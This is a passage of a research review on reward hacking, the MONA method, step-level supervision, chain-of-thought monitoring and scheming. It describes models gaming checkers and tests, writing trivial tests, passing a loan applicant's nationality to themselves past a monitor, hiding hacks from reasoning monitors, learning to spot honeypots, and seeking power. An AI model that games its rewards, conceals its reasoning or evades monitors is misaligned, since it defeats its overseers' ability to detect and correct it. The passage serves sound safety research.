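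Later work found the same pattern in other training setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used AI judges to check responses against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, performance on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, performance was still improving at the final checkpoint.

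Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a given amount of data can take a developer. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory puts the achievable gain at roughly

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly: by this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings, and they selected and reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

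All the experiments with gold models measure only the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data, so they miss any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### Training against filtering

Best-of-*n* is a kind of filtering, and some researchers think filtering is inherently safer than reinforcement learning. They argue that truth and persuasiveness are correlated in ordinary text, and that filtering preserves this correlation because it selects from that text, while training can break it.

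In the discussion under Shlegeris's 2022 post, Sam Marks gave a toy example that he worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model has three modules. The first makes outputs both true and persuasive, the second only true, and the third only persuasive. The model combines the modules using weights that add up to one, and the developer can measure only persuasiveness.

Suppose the weights are equal and the first and third modules vary by the same amount. If the developer filters for persuasive outputs, half of the extra persuasiveness comes from the first module on average, so each added point of persuasiveness raises the truth score by half a point. Suppose instead that the developer trains for persuasiveness, and training changes only the weights. If the third module is even slightly more persuasive on average than the first, it ends up with all the weight, and the truth score falls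 to zero.

A reply pointed out that the model in the example cannot produce the outputs that filtering would select, because the weights must add up to one. A model flexible enough to reach the penalised optimum would not have this problem. Marks attributed this limit more to the model's structure than to the weights, but also doubted that the example explained the over-optimisation seen in practice, since best-of-*n* leads to over-optimisation too.

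The measurements mostly support the reply. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores under both methods. Reinforcement learning did worse at first but reached a higher peak. It also moved much further from the starting model, so comparing the two at equal divergence is misleading.

Reinforcement learning does seem to find more hacks than best-of-*n* filtering for the same number of attempts. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. A model that was not told to look for loopholes proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the outcomes. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, and best-of-*n* rediscovered 54%. The trained model also saw a growing list of patches for loopholes it had already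 used, but that alone does not explain its lead, because a model that saw patches without training found only 43%. So filtering may be safer in practice mainly because it searches less effectively, and a developer who filtered heavily enough to match the trained model's scores would lose much of that safety.

### Automatic checkers

Reward hacking persists even when a program, rather than a human rater or learned reward model, checks the answers. In the earlier example, the policy is asked how many pressure-relief valves failed inspection. If the checker accepts any reply containing the number 2, the policy can pass by listing every number from 1 to 10. The developer can require an exact match, but the policy may still guess "2" without reading page 31. Wang and colleagues include guessing and invented reasoning among the hacks that checkers fail to prevent, and add that a coding agent may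 rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) separates the effect of a faulty score from the effect of the training method unusually well. Models were trained to explain decisions made by rules written as executable code, so a program could calculate the true reward for every output. The experimenters then damaged this checker in seven ways, each affecting one stage of the reward calculation, and compared the results with training on the exact reward. Training with one over-generous checker lowered the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and a second did more harm. The training method was the same with and without the damage, so the faulty score was responsible. The experiments used models with 4 billion parameters and one training recipe, which limits how far the effect sizes generalise.

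A policy's real performance can improve even as its checker accepts more wrong answers. Suppose that out of every 100 answers from a policy, a checker at first accepts 40, of which 30 are correct and 10 are wrong. After training, it accepts 80, of which 50 are correct and 30 are wrong. The wrong share of accepted answers has grown from 25% to 37.5%, yet the policy is right more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in Skalse's sense, which requires correctness to fall while acceptance rises. A developer who counts only exploits could confuse the two.

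Part of an answer may also be impossible to check. In the tasks studied in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can earn the reward by declaring a program correct without proof, whether or not the declaration is true. When the program is faulty, the honest alternative is to look for a counterexample, which the model may fail to find. Bluffing can then be the more reliable way to earn reward, even though no person is judging and every counterexample is checked exactly.

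### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for all these cases, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human aims have many dimensions, and every evaluator compresses them into a simple score. Different behaviours then receive the same score, as when a sound proof and a fabricated one both end in the right answer. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce, and with repeated training the policy and evaluator come to share blind spots. The survey sorts the resulting hacks by whether they target surface features such as length, the reasoning behind an answer, the evaluator itself, or the tests and tools around it.

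The survey's account rightly treats human, AI and program evaluators as versions of the same thing, but it is less convincing as an explanation. Compressing an evaluation into a single number cannot be the problem by itself, since the survey's notation also represents the true objective as a single number. Such a score causes trouble only when it ranks policies in the wrong order, and the survey offers no measure of compression that would predict where those errors are or how large they will be.

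Some of its stronger claims also go beyond the evidence. The survey calls eventual decline a "structural guarantee", but Kwa and colleagues proved that quality can keep rising when error is light-tailed and independent. The survey also proposes to explain why hacking gets worse as models get smarter, yet Gao and colleagues found no such increase between their two policy sizes. They compared only two sizes, and their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, so the claim may still hold for current systems. For now, the hypothesis is more useful for classifying hacks than for predicting them.

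### What still differs between methods

Many objections to particular methods are instances of this general problem. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to move between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. They list this among the problems of human feedback, but a program judging from the same camera image would have rewarded the same trick. Other objections also concern different errors in the score that optimisation can exploit: raters reward long answers, an AI judge has blind spots, a debate judge can believe a persuasive falsehood, and a helper can miss a hazard.

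The methods can still differ in how large their errors are, how those errors are distributed, and how easily a policy finds them. A judge who is slightly wrong about everything may do less harm than one who is nearly always right but occasionally gives an enormous score to nonsense. A policy will start exploiting a bias toward longer answers almost at once, whereas a hack that requires a precise sequence of steps may never appear in training.

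Ordinary accuracy tests measure only the first of these. Wang and colleagues report that AI judges that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than judges that answer directly, but that much of this advantage shrinks or even reverses once a policy is trained against the judges. To compare methods fairly, researchers would therefore have to train a policy against each evaluator and measure the quality of the policy's work by independent means.

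## Rewarding results or approving steps

One remedy is to make the evaluator more accurate, which leaves fewer errors for a model to learn to exploit. Another is to keep the same evaluator but change what it scores, so that the model's reward doesn't depend on what happens after it acts.

### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this change in 2022, while building a research assistant at Ought, a research organisation. They pointed out that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, despite having no record of similar telescopes to go on, because its plan and parts were well understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason.

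Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument is partly about which tasks AI will be good at. A developer can find out within half an hour whether a video holds people's attention, but may wait decades to learn whether a vaccine policy worked. Training on results therefore favours skills with quick feedback, such as persuasion, over long-range forecasting and policy advice. They also argue that as systems become more capable, the easiest way to a high score may be to corrupt the sensors or institutions that produce it. They expect process supervision, which they call "safety by construction", to reduce this danger if people understand what each component does and have good reason to think it works well.

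Stuhlmüller and Byun also state the main objection, which is that a developer can almost always do better on any single metric by training end to end, adjusting all the components together to raise the final score. The components then drift away from the separate jobs that people understood. End-to-end training replaced more structured systems in both computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun reply that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by reviewing every proposed change and rejecting those that made it harder to understand. A reader asked why anyone running such a system would install that check while under pressure to improve the metric. The reader thought reuse was a more likely advantage, since a developer can train one general vision network and put it in many different robots.

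The objection has held up well so far. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding the answer and letting the model find any reasoning that leads to it. Whether process supervision is worth its drawbacks depends on which failures it removes. Ought's proposal makes that hard to determine because it changes three things at once: it makes the steps smaller, has people judge them in advance, and stops results from affecting the score.

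### How MONA changes the objective

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, isolates the effect of results on the score. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy in situation *s*ᵢ learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

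The first term is the reward for this action. The second is the expected reward from all later steps up to the last one, *T*, with a discount factor γ that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the second term and maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The policy can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

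Suppose the policy writes a checklist for the chemical plant summary and then writes the summary. A thorough checklist earns 7 points from the rater, and the summary judged against it earns 6. An easy checklist earns 5, but the summary then earns 9. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the easy checklist with 14 points and the thorough one with 13, so the policy learns to write easy checklists. Under MONA, each checklist is credited only with its own score, 5 or 7, so the policy learns to write thorough ones even if the rater notices nothing wrong.

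Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect than single-step ones. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and a long strategy can lead to situations no human has seen.

The MONA paper states the change in incentives as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward. All those rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, paths to later rewards still exist, but only the current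 approval and immediate reward count, so the incentive ends with the current step.

The proof is short because the diagram already contains most of the conclusion. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem also describes incentives, which do not determine behaviour, so a myopic policy may set up a hack by accident if the set-up looks good on its own.

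Farquhar and colleagues prove two further results about performance. If approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy. But "best" means best according to the reward the developer wrote down. If that reward can be hacked, the best policy may be a hack, and training on that policy's future reward as approval would reinforce the hack.

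### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. An AI judge scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not how well the tests covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of these tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set in which every test had the same right answer. The programs scored well on these tests and badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's programs earned a lower training score but did better on the good tests. Both policies tried writing trivial tests during training, but only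 ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced this behavior.

The loan environment tested whether a model would secretly pass information to itself. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

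The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never found anything to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that nationality was driving its decisions. In one example, a teacher had $355 left each year after expenses, which the rewritten application described favourably when the teacher was Welsh but called extremely low when the teacher was English. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

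The third environment was a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to score once, but it could score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did the task as intended, while agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another run, they started training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behaviour.

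These results are good evidence that later rewards caused the hacks, because the judge, the monitor and the data stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about how often such hacks would arise elsewhere, because the researchers designed each environment to make a hack possible. In an auction environment left out of the main results, the researchers expected two AI bidders under ordinary reinforcement learning to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, and bid much as they did under MONA in the end. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up.

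### When approval depends on results

Human approval is expensive, so a developer might prefer to generate it automatically, for example by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task from the current step and using the final reward as approval for that step. The frozen copy does not learn, so training cannot produce a private code shared between the policy's earlier and later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment, and the hacking came back. The policy learned to express nationality through the tone of the rewritten application, and the frozen decision-maker responded to it. Training was still myopic, but the approval now gave the policy information about the final result.

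Other shortcuts have the same weakness. Suppose an overseer bases approval on a prediction market's forecast of how well each rewritten application will do. Traders may notice that the wording reveals the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bid the approval up. The overseer would then be rewarding a hack without understanding it. Myopic training is therefore not enough without foresight approval.

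### What MONA does not fix

In the coding environment, the model could also hack the reward in a single step by copying the expected test answers into its program. MONA does not discourage this or flattery. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better evaluation and keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Each step must also be too small to do unacceptable damage by itself, which may be a severe restriction for very capable systems.

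MONA also limits performance. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would probably not have taught it. In Go, losing such moves would only weaken play, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is unreliable, a strategy that no one understands might be brilliant or might be exploiting an error, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, arguing that developers could probably still detect and patch hacks before they did catastrophic harm. Byrnes rejects MONA as a solution for powerful AI.

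MONA's usefulness also depends largely on whether developers can produce good approval at scale. Heath (2026) returned to the camera environment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Using DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full training runs, he confirmed that a neural-network agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA. He then replaced the exact approval with a learned estimate of how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour rather than hacking.

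The best agent trained on learned approval never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and used a single random seed for most runs. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, as Heath acknowledges. His experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. A longer run might produce a competent agent or cause hacking to return.

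### Step scores without myopia

"Process supervision" usually refers to a weaker method than MONA, in which reinforcement learning still maximises the total of the step scores over the whole episode. The agents that reward-hacked in the coding and loan environments had step-level rewards of this kind.

Early research on step scores was about mathematics and mostly tested whether they make models more accurate. Uesato and colleagues concluded from experiments on word problems that outcome feedback is the cheaper choice when the answer can be checked reliably and completely. They found process feedback usually better when no such check exists or when the reasoning itself matters, as in education.

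*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback. A small model wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem. The researchers trained some reward models on labels for each step and others on labels for the whole solution, then had each reward model pick the best of 500 new solutions. The models trained on step labels chose better solutions at every amount of data. Checking final answers did worse partly because it accepted solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but step labels still gave better results when a large reward model labelled the whole solutions instead. The reward models only chose among finished solutions, so the comparison did not test what a policy would learn by optimising against them.

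Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether step labels have a fundamental advantage. They suppose that a developer has *N* recorded attempts at a task with *H* steps and knows only the total reward of each. The developer looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then uses them to estimate how well a new policy π would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in that estimate is at most a constant times

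$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy, π. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of π's probability of taking an action to that of the policy that produced the data.

Coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the choices in the recorded attempts were random. Each option appears in about half the attempts, so *C* is at most 2 if earlier choices do not change later situations. This holds even though any particular sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million attempts. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

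Those factors can be large in practice. To keep the error bound fixed when the number of steps doubles, a developer needs eight times as many attempts, even if *C* stays the same. According to the thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), training with step labels takes about 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step solution and about 21.7 times fewer for a 100-step solution. Coverage is also harder for language models, because their situation at each step usually includes everything they have written so far. Two different sequences then never lead to the same situation, so *C* can be as large as it would be for whole sequences. This makes learning harder with either kind of label, so the comparison between them still holds, but the guarantee may be of little use.

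The theorem has little bearing on safety, because it assumes that each total is the sum of the true step rewards. Suppose the hurried contractor gives a high total score to a summary that omits the failed valves. The method would then recover step rewards that reward the omission, whereas a contractor who reviewed that step directly might have objected. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of delivering the same information, but the safety case for approving steps depends on the overseer supplying different information.

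Another of their results shows that a statistically efficient step score can still be unsafe. If a developer can have some policy finish the task from any point, an ideal step score is that policy's *advantage*, meaning how much better it does after taking the step than it does on average from the same point. These scores are popular because they need no human labels, but they come from results, which MONA excludes. If the checker can be fooled, a step that sets up a successful hack would have a high advantage.

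### Scoring the model's written reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, looks like an ideal place to approve steps because it often reveals a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second model watch an OpenAI model during training on coding tasks. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs, even though it was weaker than the model it watched.

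They then trained a model to pass its tests without triggering the monitor that read its reasoning. The model could avoid the monitor's penalty either by not hacking the tests or by not mentioning the hacks in its reasoning. At first it solved more problems honestly. With further training it still hacked at a substantial rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the hacks, so the monitor missed nearly all of them.

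Baker and colleagues present this as a complication for Ought's "safety by construction". Penalising bad reasoning is a form of process supervision, and here it made the process harder to see. They recommend leaving the reasoning unscored so that it stays useful for monitoring, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. On this view, rewarding only the outcome has a safety advantage because it puts less pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning.

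Their experiment does not count against MONA in the same way, because the model still received the full reward for passing its tests. If a developer treated a written plan as a separate step and gave it no credit for later success, training would not reward a misleading plan for the hack it concealed. The model could still write a misleading plan to get the overseer to approve the plan itself, which is a single-step hack.

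Developers can end up training a model's reasoning even when they mean to leave it unscored. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* relays Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of one model's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected two other Claude models. Scoring only the outputs can still affect the reasoning, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

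Farquhar and colleagues found an example by accident when they reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one run of the loan experiment, so that the model gained reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it indirectly instead. They think it was reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment, probably because of earlier safety training, and therefore found the indirect strategy first. So the penalty probably did not cause the concealment in the original experiment either, since the reward for accurate loan decisions and the model's existing habits were enough to produce it.

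A faulty output score can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, even when nobody scores the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on the same prompts, giving one model a correct reward and the other a reward that favoured something outside the prompt's instructions. The models with faulty rewards learned to hack, but in their reasoning they mostly kept discussing the task as described in the prompt, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. The faulty rewards directly contradicted the instructions, which may make the effect larger than it would be with subtler errors. Yan and Hewitt reduced the effect by having another model infer what the reward favoured and adding that description to the prompts during training. Monitoring improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average,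 depending on the measure.

Outcome-based training can also make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found this effect when models were trained on automatically checked answers, but it depended heavily on the training data and did not come from models relying more on their written reasoning. OpenAI has found that current models are poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to, and that this control weakens with more post-training. That finding is reassuring about models that might deliberately hide a plan, but less so about Yan and Hewitt's models, which did not need this control because training reinforced outputs that their reasoning did not explain.

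Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. In three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, this restored most or all of what monitors had lost. Mutual information would also be high if the reasoning predicted the output in a code that only the model could read, so developers would still need to check that an independent monitor could follow the reasoning. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest scoring only part of the reasoning. A model could submit a plan for approval while the rest of its reasoning went unscored, although Drori and colleagues' results suggest that habits learned in the plan might spread to the rest.

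## Why good behaviour in training leaves motives undetermined

Even if every score the judge gives in training is correct, the policy could still end up behaving well for the wrong reason, because the scores depend only on what the policy does with training inputs.

Two policies could put serious hazards, such as the failed valves, at the top of every summary in training for different reasons. One has learned to report whatever matters most to the reader's safety, and the other to report whatever the judge will check. Because a flawless judge checks everything, their summaries and scores are identical during training. Their summaries differ only when an engineer asks for one that nobody will check.

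A policy's average score and its penalty for drifting from the starting model depend only on how likely it is to give each response to each training input. If two policies match on all of those probabilities, they get the same average score and the same penalty. Which one results from training therefore depends on the starting model, the data and the learning algorithm. The developer may not find out which one they have until the policy receives an input unlike those in training.

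None of the four methods closes this gap. An opposing debater, a trained helper or a constitution can make the score more accurate, but in this example the score is already perfect. Approving steps shows the judge more of the policy's behaviour, but two policies can also match on every step. The gap exists even without scores, since a model that learned by imitating good summaries could be following either rule. In its most general form, this objection applies to all learning from finite data.

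### Goal misgeneralisation and scheming

The simplest failures of this kind involve no deceit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. This is *goal misgeneralisation*: learning a goal that fits the training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. Unlike reward hacking, it can occur even when every score is correct. The remedy is also fairly clear, since running right stops earning reward if the developer moves the coin around.

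Scheming is harder to train away. A scheming policy behaves well in training to further a hidden aim, for example by getting developers to deploy it unchanged. Moving the coin would not expose such a policy, because it would work out what earns reward and collect the coin anyway.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, lists three conditions for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the *episode*, the period over which training gives it an incentive to act. It must also expect that scoring well now will bring more power later, for itself or for other AIs. In 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25%. His estimate assumes a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than humans and was trained through pretraining and human feedback on long, varied, real-world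 tasks.

A model could also pursue reward for its own sake, with no further plan. Ajeya Cotra has called such a model a "sycophant", in contrast to a "schemer", and Carlsmith calls it a terminal training-gamer, in contrast to an instrumental one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats both contrasts as versions of the same distinction.

### Different motives, equal scores

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines a motivation for X narrowly, as a pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. Reinforcement learning strengthens such a pattern if the resulting behaviour scores well, so different motivations can do equally well in training. The paper describes three kinds that could in principle earn the highest possible reward.

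| Motivation | Why it scores well in training | What may happen in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something close to it | It aims directly at what training selects for | The model keeps following whatever developers reward, but its behaviour is hard to predict when nobody is scoring it |
| Scheming for a long-term aim | Good scores are a route to later influence | The model tries to gain power |
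| A patchwork of narrower motivations | Each one covers the tasks where it pays | Anything from ordinary behaviour to a bid for power, depending on the patchwork |

The motivation the developer intended can earn the highest score only if the reward is accurate. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward, a motivation to follow instructions won't score highest. Training may still produce that motivation, because it rarely finds the best-scoring policy.

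Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss what might favour one motivation over another when both fit training equally well. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. But a scheming model must also reason from its long-term aim to the score, and this extra step may slow it down or weaken if training never uses it. The intended motivation may have an early advantage if pretraining and the developer's instructions have made it familiar. These considerations favour different motivations, and nobody has measured how much each one matters. The follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original left out an important influence, which is how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations.

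### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes makes the stronger claim that behaviour-only reward pushes a policy towards a bad motive. A policy can learn to avoid breaking rules only by breaking some and losing reward, and the judge will miss some violations. "Follow the rules" therefore sometimes earns less reward than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them", and Byrnes expects training to settle on the second motive.

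Some made-up numbers show when this would happen. Suppose a violation gains one point if the judge misses it and costs five if the judge catches it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the average gain is

$$(1-p)-5p = 1-6p$$

which is positive when *p* is below one in six. A judge who catches 90% of violations makes indiscriminate rule-breaking a very bad bet. But if the policy can recognise a violation that has only a 5% chance of detection, that violation gains 0.7 points on average. Training then rewards the policy for telling the safe violations from the risky ones.

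A developer might respond with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check, but he expects a policy that loses reward in a honeypot to get better at recognising traps. He compares it to a prisoner punished for several failed escape attempts, who has learned that those attempts were bad ideas but would still walk out through an unguarded open door. He also does not expect a preference for simple rules to help, because game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

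Byrnes makes this claim mainly about a future AI that learns much as a brain does. He extends it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, which he thought was not yet true in 2025. He thinks today's reinforcement learning from human feedback is too weak to produce plans for seizing power. He worries more that scaling up training on automatically checked answers could gradually dilute the good behaviour that models pick up in pretraining.

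A commenter on the post objected that any reward covers a bounded period, so training reinforces secret power-seeking only if it increases reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people routinely plan much further ahead than that, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, whose thirty-year career plan is longer than the child has been alive. This answer is reasonable for an agent that judges plans by imagining their consequences, but it's less clear that it applies to current language models. Byrnes also said that he was setting aside training on checked answers.

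The commenter also pointed out that overseers only have to be good enough that the policy can't systematically exploit them. In the example above, they would have to prevent the policy from identifying violations that have less than a one-in-six chance of being detected. Byrnes granted that AI assistants might keep a comparably capable model in check, but maintained that the model would still want to escape if it were certain of success. That conclusion seems premature, because if the policy never reliably benefits from violations in training, Byrnes's account no longer explains why it would come to favour them.

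Byrnes had also argued that the AI assistants would themselves be scheming. The commenter answered that a developer could start with human overseers, who aren't scheming against the project, and then use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to what he had written and revised the post, though he doubts the plan for other reasons.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

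Alex Turner disputes a premise behind many predictions of reward-seeking, that a policy trained on reward will come to care about reward. In his account, reward strengthens whichever computations led to it. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Its network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those computations. If the bin is in a blue room, there is little reason to expect the robot to start pursuing blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to pursue reward. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

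Turner made this argument in 2022. He later acknowledged he had overlooked that pretraining might give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Human feedback could then strengthen those thoughts. His original argument also gives developers little reason for confidence about motives in general. If reward strengthens whatever happens to accompany it, it may strengthen something the developer did not intend, as it did with the coin.

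*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking would spread. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. The model builds on the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,(s_R-s_L)$$

where *s*_R is the average score of attempts with such reasoning and *s*_L is the average score of attempts without it. If reward-seeking begins in one attempt in a thousand and keeps an advantage of 0.1, it reaches half of all attempts after about 69 units of time. But the advantage may not last, because the model also gets better at the tasks themselves. If *s*_L catches up early enough, reward-seeking remains rare.

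In the simulations, training on more varied tasks favoured reward-seeking. Reasoning about the grader can help with many tasks, so practice on one task carries over to others. The result assumes that such reasoning gives an initial advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. The post presents this as a hypothesis and proposes experiments to test it. It does not claim that reward-seeking must turn out badly, since a model that reasoned about what a good judge would reward might behave well.

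### Counting possible motives

Another argument for expecting scheming is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to score well, while relatively few other goals would produce the same scores. If schemers outnumber the other policies that score well, training might seem more likely to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an example about addition. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network trains on 992 of these problems, the number of input-output rules that fit its training data perfectly is

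$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these rules give wrong answers to the remaining problems. By the counting argument, the network should almost certainly fail on new sums, but real networks generalise to them.

Bad solutions are also fairly easy to reach. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately looked for networks that classified their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. They found many close to the network that ordinary training produced, which was 98.5% accurate on new data. Training evidently does not pick at random from the networks that fit, so counting them is little help in predicting which one it will produce.

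Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming only justify giving it a substantial probability. Belrose and Pope think their reply defeats that version too. Their reply is a convincing criticism of counting, but it does not show that motives generalise as reliably as addition. New addition problems closely resemble the old ones, whereas a deployed system may get opportunities unlike anything in training. Belrose and Pope themselves consider it an open question which learned patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

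They also argue that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested. Recent experiments make this argument less reassuring.

### The same behaviour, different lessons

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Models that learned to write insecure code without warning users also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced it with reinforcement learning, using an open-source environment that rewards hacking. Across four or five runs per setting, models that learned to hack became more misaligned on other tests. Training in environments that were harder to hack reduced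 the effect.

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that an undesired behaviour, such as a reward hack, is acceptable, then removes that instruction before deployment. The evaluator can reward exactly the same hack with or without the instruction, but without it the model earns reward for doing something its developer apparently doesn't want, while with it the hack is compatible with following instructions. Models learn different things in the two cases, which is strong evidence that rewards alone do not determine motives.

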